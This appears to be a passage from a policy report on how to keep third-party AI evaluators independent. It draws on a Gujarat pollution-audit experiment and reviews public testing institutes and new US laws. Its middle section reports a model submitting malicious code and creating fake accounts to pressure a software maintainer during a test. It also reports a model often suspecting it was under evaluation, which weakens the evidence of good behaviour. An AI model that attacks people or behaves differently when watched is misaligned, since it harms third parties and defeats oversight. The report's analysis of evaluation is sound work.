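The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
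3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution under both systems.

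Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that share to about 5%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Better auditors choosing to join the new system therefore cannot explain the improvement. An AI tester's good record with one developer may likewise depend as much on the terms of that job as on the tester's character.

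Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. This estimate partly reflects a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts.

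Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Honest reports seem to have changed the behaviour of plants that expected the regulator to act on them.

### Why no single change gets the credit

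The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The changes also probably depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but whose work isn't checked can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Checks have less effect if plants still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors still win business. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

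The experiment gives some clues about the effect of each change. Under the new system, reported pollution fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus helped, although no comparison group got the other changes without it. Audit firms whose work the colleges had recently checked also reported more accurately at plants that still hired their own auditors, which suggests that the checks mattered too.

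The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could fade, for example if the people doing the checks began to collude with auditors. The researchers also handled the assignments themselves, and a permanent agency might not do it as fairly.

Gujarat's auditors often made up numbers. There is no evidence that frontier model testers do anything similar, so changing who hires the testers would probably have a smaller effect than it did in Gujarat. The auditors' work was also easier to check, because the colleges could measure the same chimney with the same instruments. A second AI tester can repeat a virology test, but neither tester has an instrument that shows whether a model is safe.

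Gujarat's auditors already needed certificates, could keep a client only for a limited time, and risked losing the right to work. They still gave false reports, because the plants chose and paid them. A government that licenses AI evaluators but lets developers pick among them could easily have the same problem.

### Testers paid by governments

A government can avoid developers' fees by employing the testers itself. Taxpayers fund both the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its US counterpart, so neither relies on contracts with developers to pay its staff. The UK institute does have some financial ties to developers. Anthropic was among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research that the institute launched in 2025. That money supports research rather than the institute's tests, but a report on an Anthropic model should mention it.

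The UK institute has published findings that a developer would not have chosen to advertise. During one of the institute's tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said when asked separately that such an attack would be harmful.

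The institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so it was also investigating its own work. This is the self-review threat in the Yellow Book. An outside reviewer would have been better placed to judge whether the test was set up safely.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, and that nobody was defending the network. This alarming finding is weaker evidence of independence than the report on Mythos 5, because it supported the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had already given both models for cyber risk.

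Another report that month, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, was less convenient for Anthropic. It reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which makes its good behaviour in such evaluations less reassuring. A tester that sold alignment evaluations would have had a reason to play this down, because it also makes the tester's product look less useful.

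CAISI publishes less and seems to have released only a few of its evaluations. One, in September 2025, found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones. The finding may well be right, but it suited the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology. Readers would have more reason to trust it if CAISI published its unflattering results on American models as readily.

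### Political pressure on public testers

Public testers depend on ministers instead of clients. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. There is no evidence that the partnership changed a test result, but a government that wants a company's investment has a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

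The US centre is more exposed. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and a federal bill would write it into law. Until Congress passes that bill, a later secretary could presumably reorganise or close the centre without a vote.

Independent agencies may offer less protection than they once did. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and predicts more partisan influence over them. This is one reason it recommends that private auditors do the testing under government oversight.

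Rules like those of the development banks could be a partial remedy. Parliament could appoint the head of the UK institute for a fixed term, approve the budget several years ahead, and let the institute publish without a minister's consent. Politicians could still cut the budget eventually, but they would find it harder to punish the institute for a particular report.

### If a company withholds a model

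Both governments rely mainly on voluntary agreements for access to models before release. If a developer refused, the UK institute could test the public version, usually with its safeguards on, but by then people would already be using the model. If the developer kept the model for its own staff, the institute might never test it.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the authority to design an evaluation from control over the computing power, data, money and model access it needs. In their study of 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa, evaluators who had only the authority to design the evaluation never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and few of the projects resemble tests of unreleased models, but the distinction applies to rich countries too. For example, the UK institute can design its own tests and pay for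 its own computers, but it still needs access to the developer's model.

Smaller countries control even less. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten public institutes. In each, the lead institutes also ran the models. In 2025 Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. It may have improved the tests considerably but been unable to repeat them. If the UK lost access, another country's institute could not simply take its place.

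A government could give its testers a legal right of access. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that does not provide it. The UK has no equivalent power. Its institute can object publicly and ministers can apply pressure, but a developer that expects a damaging result may still refuse and accept the embarrassment.

### What the new American laws say

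Four main laws and bills take different approaches to outside evaluators.

| Law or bill | Status | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who approves evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody in advance, but auditors must be competent |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, it is a pilot | The state's consumer protection department |
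| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, not passed | Yes, for large developers | The Commerce Department, for assessors of the largest developers |

California's law creates an official status, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for evaluators that show enough expertise, but it doesn't require developers to hire one. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria. An IVO must not depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management, and the agency must create procedures for suspending an IVO whose conflicts of interest impair its independence.

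A company may pay its IVO "at reasonable market rates", but neither side may tie the payment to the result. A developer could still give its next contract to a more lenient firm, as it could under OpenAI's similar rule. The market rate may also be too low for good work. In Gujarat, it did not cover the cost of the measurements.

A developer also has a reason to want a favourable report. Under the California law, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that the system underwent an audit meeting the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Connecticut's pilot offers verified companies similar help in civil cases. These benefits could persuade developers to accept evaluation voluntarily, but they also make a lenient evaluator more valuable to them.

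Connecticut's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), and a research institute must evaluate the pilot. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the law in a statement released by Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs. She described a system in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed experts check them, and companies choose to take part for the benefits. This is reasonable to try in a small pilot, though a company has less reason to volunteer the more it has to hide.

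### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

From 2028, Illinois will require an annual independent audit of any developer that trains the largest models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York law have no such requirement. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The first penalty would be less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue, so publicity may matter more than the fine.

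The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, forbids the developer and auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. It also requires the auditor to list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have. This duty is clearer than AEF-1's checklist question about simultaneous employment, though the auditor still decides what counts as a conflict.

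The Senate version gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted copies of documents the developer has published. Few voluntary testers have this right. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own published safety framework, and whether its internal controls work. An auditor could find that a developer had fully complied with a weak framework, so the audit is closer to a financial audit than to a judgement of whether the model is safe.

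The developer also publishes the report, after removing trade secrets and material that could endanger security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. But the Senate version allows the same redactions when the state asks to see the report, so even a regulator might be unable to check whether the developer removed too much.

### The federal bill and Anthropic's draft

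Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. In September it was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would require large developers to have an annual independent audit, and very large ones to also undergo continuing assessments by licensed IVOs, according to BillTrack50. Kalkar and colleagues say these assessments would take place every six months.

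An official in the Commerce Department would license and oversee the IVOs, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company that built it. That would give an evaluator's warning more force, much as the threat of closure gave Gujarat's dirtiest plants a reason to respond. But *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the bill does little to set up this office. If the office is short of staff, it may approve evaluators without checking their reports.

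The bill would also stop states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, third-party audits and incident reports. A single national standard would save developers from repeating similar audits, but it would prevent a state from trying a better way of choosing auditors.

An earlier federal draft, from June 2026, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would have stopped developers from threatening to sue over honest but damaging reports. It would also have protected careless evaluators from lawsuits by people their reports misled, removing one of the pressures that financial auditors face.

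Anthropic proposed a different plan in a draft bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues report that such a risk would have to involve at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model.

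Without a licence requirement, new testers could enter this small field more easily, but it would be harder to exclude those with poor methods or undisclosed ties. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. A developer has an interest in the rules for its own evaluators, though that does not make every proposal in the draft wrong.

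Licensing is probably the less important part of the dispute. Kalkar and colleagues list eight enacted or proposed American frameworks, and don't mention evaluators being centrally assigned or paid in any of them. Central assignment and central payment were two of the main changes in Gujarat.

### Proposals for a common fund

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to companies, so that companies would no longer hire their own. It argues that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by developers or vendors they select. That is broadly true of the private market, but public testers also evaluate models.

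Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar fund with compulsory fees. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would help run the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies paying the fees nor the original evaluator could block that work.

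| Change in Gujarat | Illinois audits | Kalkar and colleagues' fund |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the evaluator | No, the developer chooses | Yes |
| A central fund pays | No, the developer pays | Yes, from compulsory fees |
| Others re-check a random sample | No | Yes, with money set aside to repeat tests |
| Accuracy affects pay | No | Partly, since evaluators would pay to redo unsupported work |

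The federation's fee would be voluntary, which is a serious weakness. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30% of plants submitted no report in a given year, and the researchers suspected that especially dirty plants were among them. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out of a voluntary clearinghouse. The scheme might still be useful if governments or large customers refused to buy from companies that did not take part.

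There are precedents for compulsory fees. American drug companies pay fees that help fund the government's review of new medicines. Publicly traded companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, but they still choose those auditors, so this is a precedent only for collecting the money. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. There is little precedent beyond the Gujarat experiment for assigning AI evaluators centrally.

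Kalkar and colleagues also discuss Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over the company's decisions about online posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust and cannot take the money back. This protected the board from an angry reaction to a single decision, but the board still needs Meta to add more money. An AI developer could set up such a trust for its testers without waiting for Congress. The arrangement would be stronger if the trust, rather than the developer, also chose the testers.

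### Cost, delay and the shortage of evaluators

Cost is the weakest objection to a common fund. If ten developers equally shared a fund of $70 million a year, about what METR raised in commitments over six months in 2026, each would pay $7 million. That is 1.4% of revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Fees that rose with revenue would reduce what smaller developers pay. The Gujarat changes cost about $1,300 per plant and had estimated benefits of $7,300. The researchers call those figures tentative, and nobody has a comparable estimate for AI.

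Delay is a more serious problem. A fund that had to choose an evaluator, check security arrangements and settle a contract for every new model would use up much of a two-week testing window. It could avoid this by assigning evaluators to a developer for two years at a time, before anyone knew which models they would test. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. A longer term would give evaluators more time to grow close to the developer's staff, but the developer could not reward them with the next assignment.

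The shortage of evaluators limits how random the choice can be. If three organisations can test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and one has a financial tie to the developer, the fund has only two to choose from. Choosing between those two at random is still an improvement, because neither needs the developer's approval to get the work. The fund could also spend some of its money training new evaluators, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, though that would take years to help.

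Random checks would be easier to introduce. A public institute could repeat one in five private evaluations, the same rate as in Gujarat, using the same version of the model. A tester who completed five evaluations a year would then have about a two-in-three chance of facing at least one check:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The institute would need access to the model and the private tester's records, so developers would have to agree or a law would have to require it. The institute should probably not copy the bonus for accuracy. In Gujarat, the second reading was a good measure of the truth, but if two AI testers disagree about whether a model is deceptive, the second may be wrong. A bonus for agreement would encourage testers to guess what the institute wanted to hear.

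A common fund would also make evaluators dependent on its administrator instead of on developers, and the administrator might favour friends, large accounting firms or people with a particular view of AI. Assigning qualified evaluators at random and publishing the reasons for excluding anyone would limit this favouritism. These precautions would matter more if a single fund paid for nearly all the work, because a tester it rejected would have few other sources of funding.

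Central payment would change little for METR, which takes no fees from developers and depends on them mainly for access. Gujarat's system worked only because plants had to let the assigned auditor in. If developers could still refuse AI testers, even a generous fund would solve only METR's funding problem and not its larger problem of access.
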